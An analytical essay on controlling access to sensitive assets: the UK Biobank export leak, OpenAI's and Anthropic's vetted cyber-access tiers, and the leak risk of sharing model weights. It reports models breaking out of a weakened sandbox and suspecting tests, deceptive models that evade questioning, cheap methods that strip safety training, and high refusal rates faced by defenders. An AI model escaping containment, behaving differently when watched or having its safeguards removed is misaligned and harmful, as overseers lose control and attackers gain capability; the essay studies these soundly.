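UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data on its platform and then exported it. Since August 2024 the platform's software had blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers still needed to export their results, such as averages and statistical tables, because journals require them. A rule prohibited them from saving participants' records as results, and a training course covered this, but neither software nor staff checked the contents of the files. A user could therefore open a protected table, change it, save it under a new name and download it as a result.

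| Control | What UK Biobank relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Background checks and training for registered researchers | Two of the people blamed had never registered, so neither applied to them |
| Contract | The institution's signature and yearly declaration | Someone offered the data for sale anyway |
| Account | Only the registered researcher using the login | In two cases, by the hospitals' accounts, someone else used it |
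| Download block | Software that recognised the original files | Altered copies passed |
| Rule on results | Training and honesty | Nobody checked the files before they left |
| Monitoring | Alerts about unusual downloads and searches of the internet | UK Biobank learned of the sale from a stranger's e-mail |

The unenforced rule on results mattered more than the borrowed accounts, which are the most conspicuous failure. Even if nobody had shared or stolen a login, a registered researcher could still have exported the same table. A check on outgoing files would have had a good chance of stopping the export, whoever was logged in.

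Stronger logins might not have prevented the exports. DNAnexus' *Accessing the Research Analysis Platform* announced that accounts would need two-factor authentication from 24 June 2025. The committee doesn't date the exports, so they may have happened before then. If they happened later, the registered researchers may have approved the logins for their colleagues.

UK Biobank had some warning in March, when the campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checks, and that nobody had independently assessed whether UK Biobank met the Five Safes, the framework it claimed to follow. The framework asks for safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. For years UK Biobank's "safe settings" were whatever computers researchers had, under a contract that required them to be secure. For "safe outputs", staff reviewed publications,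 which was too late to stop anyone taking data.

UK Biobank knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check outputs. The rest of its data stayed on the platform without those checks.

### An investigation that relied on the suspects

The committee admits that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals and project leaders said, with "limited opportunity for independent verification". The hospitals had a reason to blame a student or a temporary worker, because the alternative was that a researcher they had vouched for had sold the data. The committee also did not know who the sellers were or who stood to profit.

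The platform's activity logs could provide better evidence. UK Biobank obtained backup logs going back to mid-2024, but by June it had only begun to review them and warned that they might be incomplete. In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential complains that the committee published its findings without analysing how many people had used the download function and what data they had downloaded.

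BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) calls the committee independent, but all five members served on UK Biobank's own committees, and one chaired the committee that oversees access. The secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives the committee interviewed. An outside risk expert took part, and the committee criticised UK Biobank for policing researchers too slowly, so the members were not simply protecting it, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

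The evidence that nobody bought the data is also weak. The technology minister told MPs that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought it (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). But Xianyu doesn't deliver files. Some sellers used a separate cloud drive, and the marketplace's records might not show a private deal. UK Biobank's own contractor obtained participants' data from one of the sellers, so at least that seller could deliver it.

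### Seven months of closure

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April at the government's request. It stopped calculations in progress and e-mailed 28,582 researchers. It banned the hospitals behind the three listings. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones.

The suspension lasted far longer than UK Biobank expected. It first told researchers that the platform would be back in early May. Its chief executive then announced a phased reopening from September (Collins, *UKB-RAP*, 2026), but UK Biobank missed that date too. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), he wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform secure, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. By early December access seemed to be returning. The University of Manchester's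 invitation to a meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), mentions a "staged reopening" but doesn't make clear how many researchers can already log in.

UK Biobank reported the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office on 17 April and answered its questions by 5 May. On 29 April the office's criminal investigators opened a separate inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had broken section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data. The office does not appear to have published a decision on either inquiry by early December. If the investigators identify a seller in China, bringing that person before a British court may be difficult.

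Researchers return to the platform on stricter terms. Collins planned to block downloads at first, then allow a limited number after manual checks, and allow all results to be downloaded once an automated system was ready. Institutions must be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of old data. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* adds that users will need a second login factor and that the platform will log them out after 15 minutes of inactivity.

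### Checking what leaves

Output checking puts a barrier, often called an airlock, between the platform and the outside world. A researcher who wants to take a file out sends it to a holding area, where a person or a program opens the file, looks for information about individuals, and then releases it or sends it back. A table of average blood pressure by age group can leave, but a table with one row per person can't, regardless of what the researcher has named it.

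A summary can also reveal a person's identity. If a table shows one person with a rare disease in a small village, the neighbours may know who it is. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to suppress very small numbers in what they publish and to round others, at least to the nearest five.

According to a tender notice from UK Biobank, secure research platforms have so far relied on staff to do these checks. At UK Biobank's scale, that would take more than 80 full-time employees. At £50,000 each per year, they would cost £4 million a year, or about £140 for each researcher who received the April e-mail. To avoid most of this work, UK Biobank is buying a holding system and software that uses AI to judge the files. Its committee's report dates the automated system to early 2027 in one place and between April and June in another.

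The committee goes too far in concluding that a breach like this one should no longer be possible once either kind of check is in place. Even in a careful system, a user can photograph a screen or hide records inside a file that looks harmless. The committee itself raises a harder case, in which a researcher trains an AI model on participants' records. Someone may be able to recover some of the records by prompting the trained model, and a checker won't discover this by reading the numbers in the file of weights. An airlock does make it much harder to take 500,000 rows unnoticed, the number the first seller claimed to have.

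### The copies already outside

From 2012 to mid-2024, UK Biobank let researchers download data to their own computers. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects did so, and no airlock can protect those copies. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they deleted the data when their contracts ended. In April 2026, about 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloaded data, and the last of them is due to end in April 2027.

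Many leaks from these copies are accidents. Journals want scientists to publish the code behind their results, and a researcher who uploads her project folder to a public site such as GitHub may upload participants' data with it. An investigation in March found dozens of such cases, The Next Web reports. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says there were hundreds of public leaks in the past year. UK Biobank now scans for misplaced data every day and has suspended a major American university's access because of one careless researcher.

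The committee wanted institutions to confirm that they had deleted old downloads, and then wanted audits of the institutions that posed the greatest risk. The contract had always allowed these audits. UK Biobank has turned to the accounting firm KPMG and the standards body BSI to collect evidence from about 1,000 institutions. UK Biobank's *Data deletion Inspections* (2026) cites "extreme and unavoidable urgency" as the reason for skipping a competitive tender, though some of the contracts had required deletion for more than a decade.

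The audits can't rule out that someone kept a copy on a memory stick. But an administrator who expects questions is more likely to look for forgotten copies before signing, much as defence contractors revised their scores when the Pentagon announced inspections.

### What the closure cost and what it protected

Researchers told UK Biobank about threatened thesis deadlines, missed conference submissions and delays to funded projects. UK Biobank extended every project by six months and did not charge for data storage during the closure. It has postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026), which also affects researchers who weren't using the platform in April.

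Nobody has published an estimate of the total loss, but if each of the 28,582 researchers lost only one week of work to the closure, together they lost about 620 working years of 46 weeks each. Eighty people checking outputs by hand would do that much work in nearly eight years. UK Biobank had judged manual checks too labour-intensive and was waiting for the automated system. In hindsight, hiring the checkers in 2024 would probably have been cheaper than the closure, even if they had slowed everyone down.

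The benefit to participants is harder to measure. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that person's help. Rocher points to a test by the *Guardian* in which two facts about a participant were enough to find the right record. The committee replies that the participant had cooperated. However, an employer or a former spouse might know two such facts without asking. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about 0.04% of the 425,000 whom UK Biobank tried to contact. Most of the others presumably still think the research is worth the risk, or haven't thought much about it.

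The new checks therefore seem worthwhile, and the long closure resulted largely from not having them sooner. They protect the data still on the platform and would also protect the family doctors' records that UK Biobank hopes to add. For people whose data left years ago, protection depends much more on the deletion audits.

### Health records and other files

Most of these failures could happen with any valuable file. A colleague can borrow an account, a user can disguise a copy as her own work, and an old download can sit on a forgotten server. Other owners could also trace leaks, as UK Biobank did with screenshots. A company could give each recipient a slightly different copy of a dataset, so that it can tell whose copy leaked. This helps only after a leak, and only if someone finds the copy and tells the owner.

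Other features are specific to health data. A leak might hurt volunteers who never dealt with the hospital that lost their records. These volunteers can withdraw from the study, and the regulator and the health service have a say in what UK Biobank does next. Removing names also makes a stolen health record less dangerous, whereas stolen model weights work as well for the thief as for their owner.

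Output checks suit medical research because researchers usually need to take only averages and statistical tables off the platform. A strict airlock can therefore hold back the records without harming the research. It is much less useful to someone whose work requires taking the whole file away.

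## Vetting users of restricted frontier models

People who use a restricted AI model through an interface rarely need to download a file, and the developer can cut off their access at any time. The developer can therefore tolerate misjudging users more often than the owner of a downloaded dataset can. But some answers are dangerous in themselves. If a model writes a working attack on a hospital's software, the user still has the attack after the developer closes the account.

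OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that loosen a model's restrictions for people they have vetted. These programmes deal mainly with cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code, or from someone planning to break into a system that runs it. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them, so it must either refuse both or help both. Vetting lets the developer also consider who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

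### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would get fewer refusals. Security teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

In April OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Members of the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that these members might not get zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of requests. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named some of the organisations that had signed up, mostly large companies such as Bank of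 America, Cisco, Goldman Sachs and Nvidia.

By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared them on one published software flaw. The ordinary model refused to write code to exploit the flaw. The same model wrote the code for an approved user but wouldn't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, ran the attack against a test server and took control of it.

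OpenAI also began to require better login security. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting. Organisations could instead attest that their own single sign-on resisted phishing. OpenAI could check the setting on an individual's account, but it had to rely on an organisation's statement about its sign-on.

Since August the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), every individual account had to use a hardware security key from 1 September. The company says it controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and "legal attestations".

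GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI gave it the highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and first offered it to select Daybreak Red customers, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports. OpenAI approves organisations for this model separately and verifies that they have completed the required security set-up. Requests from a customer's software must come from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who steals the customer's access key also needs access to the customer's network to use it.

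OpenAI now relies less on customers' attestations and more on technical enforcement, at least for its most dangerous model. It still can't enforce the programme's central rule, that customers test only systems they own or have permission to test. International Business Times reports that OpenAI now checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. But OpenAI usually can't ask the target's owner, so a forged permission letter might well pass.

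### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to selected organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. It later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the project, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Through the separate Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic loosened the filters on its less powerful models for vetted security teams.

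On 6 October Anthropic merged the two. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The requirements below come from Anthropic's guidance for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
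| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What Anthropic verifies | Applicant's photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie; an organisation's legal name, address and registration number | Identity and registration, plus evidence of security work, such as a certificate, an accreditation or a published vulnerability credit | Identity and registration, plus authority to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review |
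| What the applicant attests | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced every seven days; company accounts and devices; controls on outgoing network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team attestations, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| What Anthropic's system enforces | API keys that expire within seven days; no default limit on users | No API keys; at most 75 users | No API keys; at most 25 users |
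| Logs | Kept, unless exempt | Kept, unless exempt | Kept, unless exempt |

Several news reports did not clearly distinguish verification from attestation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic would ask for proof of the right security controls. The guidance tells organisations only to make sure they can attest to these controls. A testing firm could therefore claim that it runs background checks without showing Anthropic any results.

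The background checks matter because Anthropic describes identity checks only for the person who applies. In a Red Team account with 75 users, the organisation vouches for the other 74, much as a university vouches for its staff. The organisation's administrator adds them, and Anthropic requires them to belong to the team named in the application and meet the tier's security requirements.

The evidence of security work also varies in strength. A testing firm can support its application with a single recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic can look up the credit in minutes, and it would be hard to fake. But it shows only that the firm can find flaws, which a competent criminal group can also do. A small firm without a credit, an accreditation or a similar listing instead needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about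 its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent client work. The redacted document would be the easiest of these to forge, and the certified testers probably the hardest. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. Administrators count towards the limit. This prevents an approved firm from quietly opening its account to hundreds of people, though it can't prevent two people from sharing one login.

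### The rules due on 15 December

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. Anthropic advises customers to switch to workload identity federation, which uses short-lived credentials.

The console enforces the change to API keys by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply, so the change doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Phishing-resistant login may still depend on the customer's word, because Red Team applicants already attest to it and the guidance describes no test of a customer's own login system.

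Applicants for Red Team Access, one of the higher tiers, must attest that they replace their API keys every seven days, but the console activates their workspaces only after they turn API keys off. The attestation may be meant for customers who reach the models through other companies' clouds.

### Fifty trials per tier

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber operations that take several stages to plan and carry out. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges, or 50 trials per tier, with the safeguards set as a member of that tier would have them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* and ETV Bharat give the results:

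| Access | Trials that safeguards interrupted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which is how ETV Bharat describes Specialized Access, and 68% of the time (34 successes) under Red Team Access. The safeguards left at the Red Team tier therefore made no measurable difference on these ten challenges. They still block members who try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, but the challenges evidently didn't trigger those blocks.

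The four successes under Defense Access are harder to interpret. If the trials were independent, the successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. But each challenge was tried five times, so the trials weren't fully independent, and all four successes could have come from one challenge that the filters happened to miss.

OpenAI published a similar comparison in August. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the company's own set of advanced attack requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, completed 95.0%. At both companies, the middle tier still blocks most serious attack work, while the higher tier allows almost all of it.

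These tests measure what a member can do after admission, but they don't measure whether the vetting admits the right people. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for Red Team Access and ten are fronts for criminals. Anthropic's reviewers might catch all ten or none, and the benchmark result would still be 34 successes. To test the vetting, Anthropic could have someone submit invented applications and count how many pass, or publish how many approved members it later removed and why.

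The results make such a test more important. Under Defense Access, a fraud who passes the vetting still faces filters that stopped 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, the filters stopped none, so nearly all the protection comes from the vetting, the members' honesty and Anthropic's monitoring.

An honest member can also cause harm, because these models act for hours on their own and sometimes exceed their instructions. Even a perfect background check on the user wouldn't reduce this risk. Anthropic tried more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test area meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*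 (2026). This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Results without the model

Developers can avoid some of the vetting by giving customers only the model's results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A user who can only submit code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs has much less opportunity to do so.

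Claude Security scans a company's code with a Mythos model, and customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They can't ask the model to write an attack. A list of flaws would still help someone who had stolen the code, so Anthropic relies on customers to scan only code they own.

Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (June 2026) describes a partner programme that lets approved security vendors use OpenAI's models in what they sell. Anthropic separately approves each service in which a vendor's staff use Claude for clients and pass on only reviewed work. It also accepts defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which would give access to people whom only the vendor had vetted.

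### Access through a vendor in April 2026

Soon after Project Glasswing began, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised people were using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed only part of this report, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or spread beyond that environment.

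Bloomberg's account went much further. It relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on material its reporters had seen. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and used the access that came with the job. The group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They then used it regularly, according to Bloomberg, but not for hacking.

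If this is right, these people got in through a contractor and never applied for access, so the vetting of customers didn't fail. Anthropic would have had reason to check the contractor as a company that worked on its systems, but the contractor's workers could apparently reach a model that Anthropic was withholding from almost everyone. An address that outsiders can guess isn't a serious barrier, so the system should have checked at each request whether the account had permission to use that model.

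The October rules would help with part of this, because an administrator has to assign the special access to a named workspace in the console and add people to that workspace. But those rules govern customers, and a developer also has to apply similar limits to its own staff, contractors and testers. Bloomberg's account resembles the UK Biobank case, in which unregistered people allegedly used registered users' accounts.

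### Fraudulent accounts

Other outsiders don't need a restricted model. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The evidence is in Anthropic's logs, which outsiders can't examine, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so the number of accounts is best treated as a claim by an interested party.

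If the figures are correct, the average account had about 670 exchanges. A busy programmer could easily have as many, so a reviewer might see nothing odd in a single account. Anthropic said it had identified the campaigns by comparing network addresses and other technical traces across accounts. A discount or an exemption for deserving users gives other people a reason to pose as them, and Anthropic said it had also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most.

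Identity checks should work better against this kind of fraud than against a single determined attacker. Suppose a false identity that passes the checks costs $500. Equipping 24,000 accounts would cost $12 million, which might persuade a company to get its training data elsewhere. A criminal who wants help with one attack on a bank would likely pay the $500, because he needs only one account.

### The government's part in approving customers

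The US government has helped decide who may use some of these models since June 2026, when it approved a short list of customers for GPT-5.6 Sol and ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol was short-lived, and by 10 August OpenAI was offering Daybreak Blue members the model with looser filters.

The US government still has a role in the top tier of Anthropic's programme. In August the company said it was expanding Project Glasswing in collaboration with its "partners in the U.S. Government", and it now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the government. On 1 December it also made Mythos 5.2 available on a section of Amazon's cloud for US government work. Public-sector security teams must pass the Cyber Verification Program and meet further requirements, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

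There are good reasons to involve a government. It may know that a testing firm that looks ordinary works for a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic would be unlikely to learn from a business registration. It may also know who has authority to test a power grid.

Applicants can't tell what the government looks for. Anthropic tells them to show that they have permission to test critical systems and to describe the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow. It doesn't name the agency involved, explain what is checked or say whether the agency can veto an application. It also sets no target for the length of the review. A bank that hears nothing for two months won't know whether its papers are incomplete or whether an official objects to its owners. A list of approved names, like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, is even less help to a company that isn't on it.

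It is also hard to hold officials to criteria that outsiders can't see. An official could refuse a company because it poses a risk, because it has criticised the administration or because a competitor asked first, and it would receive the same answer each time. Publishing the criteria and the number of refusals would make abuse easier to spot without revealing intelligence about any one applicant.

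### Small and foreign researchers

Much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers maintain. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting gives a head start to companies that can afford it, while independent maintainers must handle the flaws that other people's tools find. Some researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download an openly available model and remove its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

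Users who are granted access seem to benefit a lot. Some of the organisations in Project Glasswing reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The organisations counted these flaws themselves, in 33 reports, and fewer than half disclosed how many they had fixed. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which used to take a larger team several months. Even if such reports overstate the gains, a maintainer without access has much more work to do by hand.

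The companies have responded partly with funding. Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also scans some open-source code for free. Individuals can also apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days, so O’Shei's objection applies less to that tier.

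Even with enough money, individuals can't apply to Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however good their record. Daybreak Blue members can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply when they use the more capable GPT-6 Astra, unless they belong to an organisation approved for Daybreak Red. A firm with one published credit for finding a flaw might therefore qualify when a professional independent researcher with hundreds could not.

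This makes some sense because an organisation has an address, officers and usually money to lose, so developers have someone to hold responsible. They could get much of the same benefit by letting an established body, such as an open-source foundation, sponsor individuals and answer for them, much as a university vouches for a visiting scholar.

Foreign researchers face further uncertainty. Project Glasswing has had members in 15 countries, and neither company limits its lower tiers to Americans. But a European grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to accept a review involving the US government. After the June order, it also has to consider that the government might cut off foreign users again, perhaps during a security test.

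A university researcher who wants to check a developer's published cyber score fits poorly into either Defense Access or Red Team Access. She couldn't reproduce the score under Defense Access, because the safeguards would interrupt nearly every trial. She would need Red Team Access, which is for testing firms and in-house teams whose job is to attack systems. OpenAI has given models to the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI, but a government institute can negotiate its own terms. A university would probably have to ask for an exception from the company whose score its researcher wants to check.

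### What members have to reveal

Applicants may have to show Anthropic a passport and take a live selfie. After approval, the company keeps a record of what they do, and staff may review requests that its automatic filters flag. This is intrusive for security researchers because their requests can contain a client's private code or details of an unrepaired flaw. Anyone who stole those records could use them to break into many systems.

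Without records, however, the developer could hardly tell if an approved member had started attacking strangers. It would also have little evidence for removing anyone or clearing someone it had unfairly suspected.

Both companies are looking for a compromise on data retention. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the records on cloud storage that they control. OpenAI can approve zero data retention separately, and GPT-6 Cyber customers who have it must set up Private Safety Processing. These arrangements suit large customers with lawyers and cloud engineers, while an individual researcher is likely to submit a passport and accept the standard terms.

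### Who decides

In April, OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automation, so that access would depend on evidence rather than an employee's opinion. Two months later, the government was approving OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company's current criteria also leave much to judgment. Besides identity, risk and intended use, they include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large antivirus company can easily argue that it has this ability, but a researcher who exposes flaws in such companies' products might find it harder, even though she may do more for security.

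Anthropic publishes more specific requirements. It tells applicants which documents to provide, gives target times for most reviews and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Still, its employees judge the evidence, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The guidance doesn't describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

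Some discretion is unavoidable, because fraudulent applicants could tailor their applications to a fixed checklist. Developers could keep that discretion and still give reasons for refusals, publish the number of refusals, and let an outside panel hear appeals. The panel would matter most for applicants who compete with the developer or want to criticise it, since the developer has an interest in keeping them out.

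### Could one developer accept another's vetting?

A security firm that wants to use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models currently has to apply to each company separately, because neither company's published rules provide for accepting the other's approval. Anthropic's approval doesn't carry over between a customer's accounts, and Anthropic counts a firm's Claude account and its developer console as separate organisations. At OpenAI, one approval covers both the chat and the programming products.

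Customers can also use Anthropic's approval with the cloud companies that sell its models. A customer proves that it controls an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, links it, and turns on its tier there. This somewhat resembles a federation, except that Anthropic makes every decision and doesn't accept anyone else's vetting.

University federations had to agree on what a member's statement meant before other members could use it, and the developers haven't yet done this. Daybreak Red and Red Team Access cover similar work, but Anthropic asks for background checks and a limited number of users, while OpenAI mentions neither in its public guidance. If OpenAI admitted a firm without a background check, Anthropic couldn't accept that approval without lowering its own standard. The two companies would also have to agree on who pays if an approved firm attacks someone.

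Sharing would save work. With 1,000 applicants and five developers, separate vetting takes 5,000 reviews and common vetting takes 1,000. It could also close a gap that separate vetting leaves open. Suppose that each developer wrongly admits 5% of impostors, and that their mistakes are independent. An impostor who applies to all five gets in somewhere with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Under common vetting, an intruder has only one chance, at 5%, but gets all five models if he succeeds. Common vetting would be safer against someone who needs help with a single attack, because one good model may be enough for him. An intruder who wanted to copy every developer's model would prefer common vetting.

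If companies shared a single vetting decision, a researcher who was wrongly refused could no longer try another company, as she can now. A shared decision would also give even more power to whoever makes it, and competition authorities might investigate if rival companies made it together.

The developers could start by sharing facts about applicants while still making their own decisions about access. Anthropic already relies on outside evidence for many of these facts, including certificates under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, accreditations from the testing body CREST and membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams. It prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry. OpenAI could use the same registries, and a trusted body could issue signed statements that a firm exists, that it holds a certificate or that a particular employee's identity has been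 checked. Each developer would apply its own rules to these statements, as a data platform does when it receives a geneticist's visas. Researchers would need to show a passport only once, to the body that signs the statement.

Warnings about removed members would be more valuable but harder to share. If Anthropic expels a firm for attacking a hospital, OpenAI needs to know that day. But Anthropic might be wrong, and a false warning could ruin a small firm. The developers would need rules on how much evidence a warning requires, how the firm can respond and when the warning expires. InCommon took years to work out comparable rules for universities, even though a university's most serious fault was often an out-of-date contact address.

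## Sharing model weights

A developer can close a user's account at any time, but it can't take back weights it has shared. Some researchers still want the weights, because certain questions about a model require examining its inner workings.

A model that hides an aim during testing may give the same answers as a model without that aim. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that questioning alone can't prove that a model has no such aim. They cite experiments in which probes, small programs that read the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of honest ones. But running a probe requires the weights and those intermediate numbers, which independent testers usually can't get. A company may still satisfy a safety law by attesting that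 its own model is safe, even if outsiders have no practical way to check. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for reading a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to settle such questions, so a copy of the weights would help a researcher but wouldn't give her certainty.

### What a copy allows

Developers protect a hosted model with filters on their own machines and with training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters and can train away its tendency to refuse. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish report that they retrained Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat on a single graphics processor for less than $200, and that it then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets.

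In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single pattern of internal activity accompanied refusals in each of 13 openly available models. They edited the weights, without retraining, so that the models could no longer produce that pattern.

The holder can also teach the model new skills, for example by training it on attack code that the developer deliberately left out of its training data. A model with 65 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, so it is easy to copy. Because the copy runs on the holder's own machines, the developer has no logs of its use and won't notice a thousand attempts to design a weapon.

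The largest models need several expensive AI chips to run, which stops hobbyists but not a company or criminal group that can rent the chips. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

### Fifty recipients

Suppose a developer gives the weights to 50 laboratories, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 keep them safe for a year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one leak is

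1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Over five years, the risk of at least one leak rises to about 92%. One leak does roughly as much damage as 50, since the copies are identical and anyone can duplicate the leaked one. To keep the yearly risk below 5%, the developer would need laboratories that each have only about a 0.1% chance of a leak per year.

In practice the risks are rarely independent, because laboratories rent storage from the same few cloud companies and run much of the same software.

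| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 recipients, each with a separate 1% risk | 10% |
| 50 recipients, each with a separate 1% risk | 39% |
| 50 recipients whose only risk is a 1% chance of a break-in at a host they all use | 1% |
| 50 recipients with a separate 1% risk each, plus a 5% risk at the shared host | 43% |
| 50 recipients with a separate 0.1% risk each, plus a 5% risk at the shared host | 10% |

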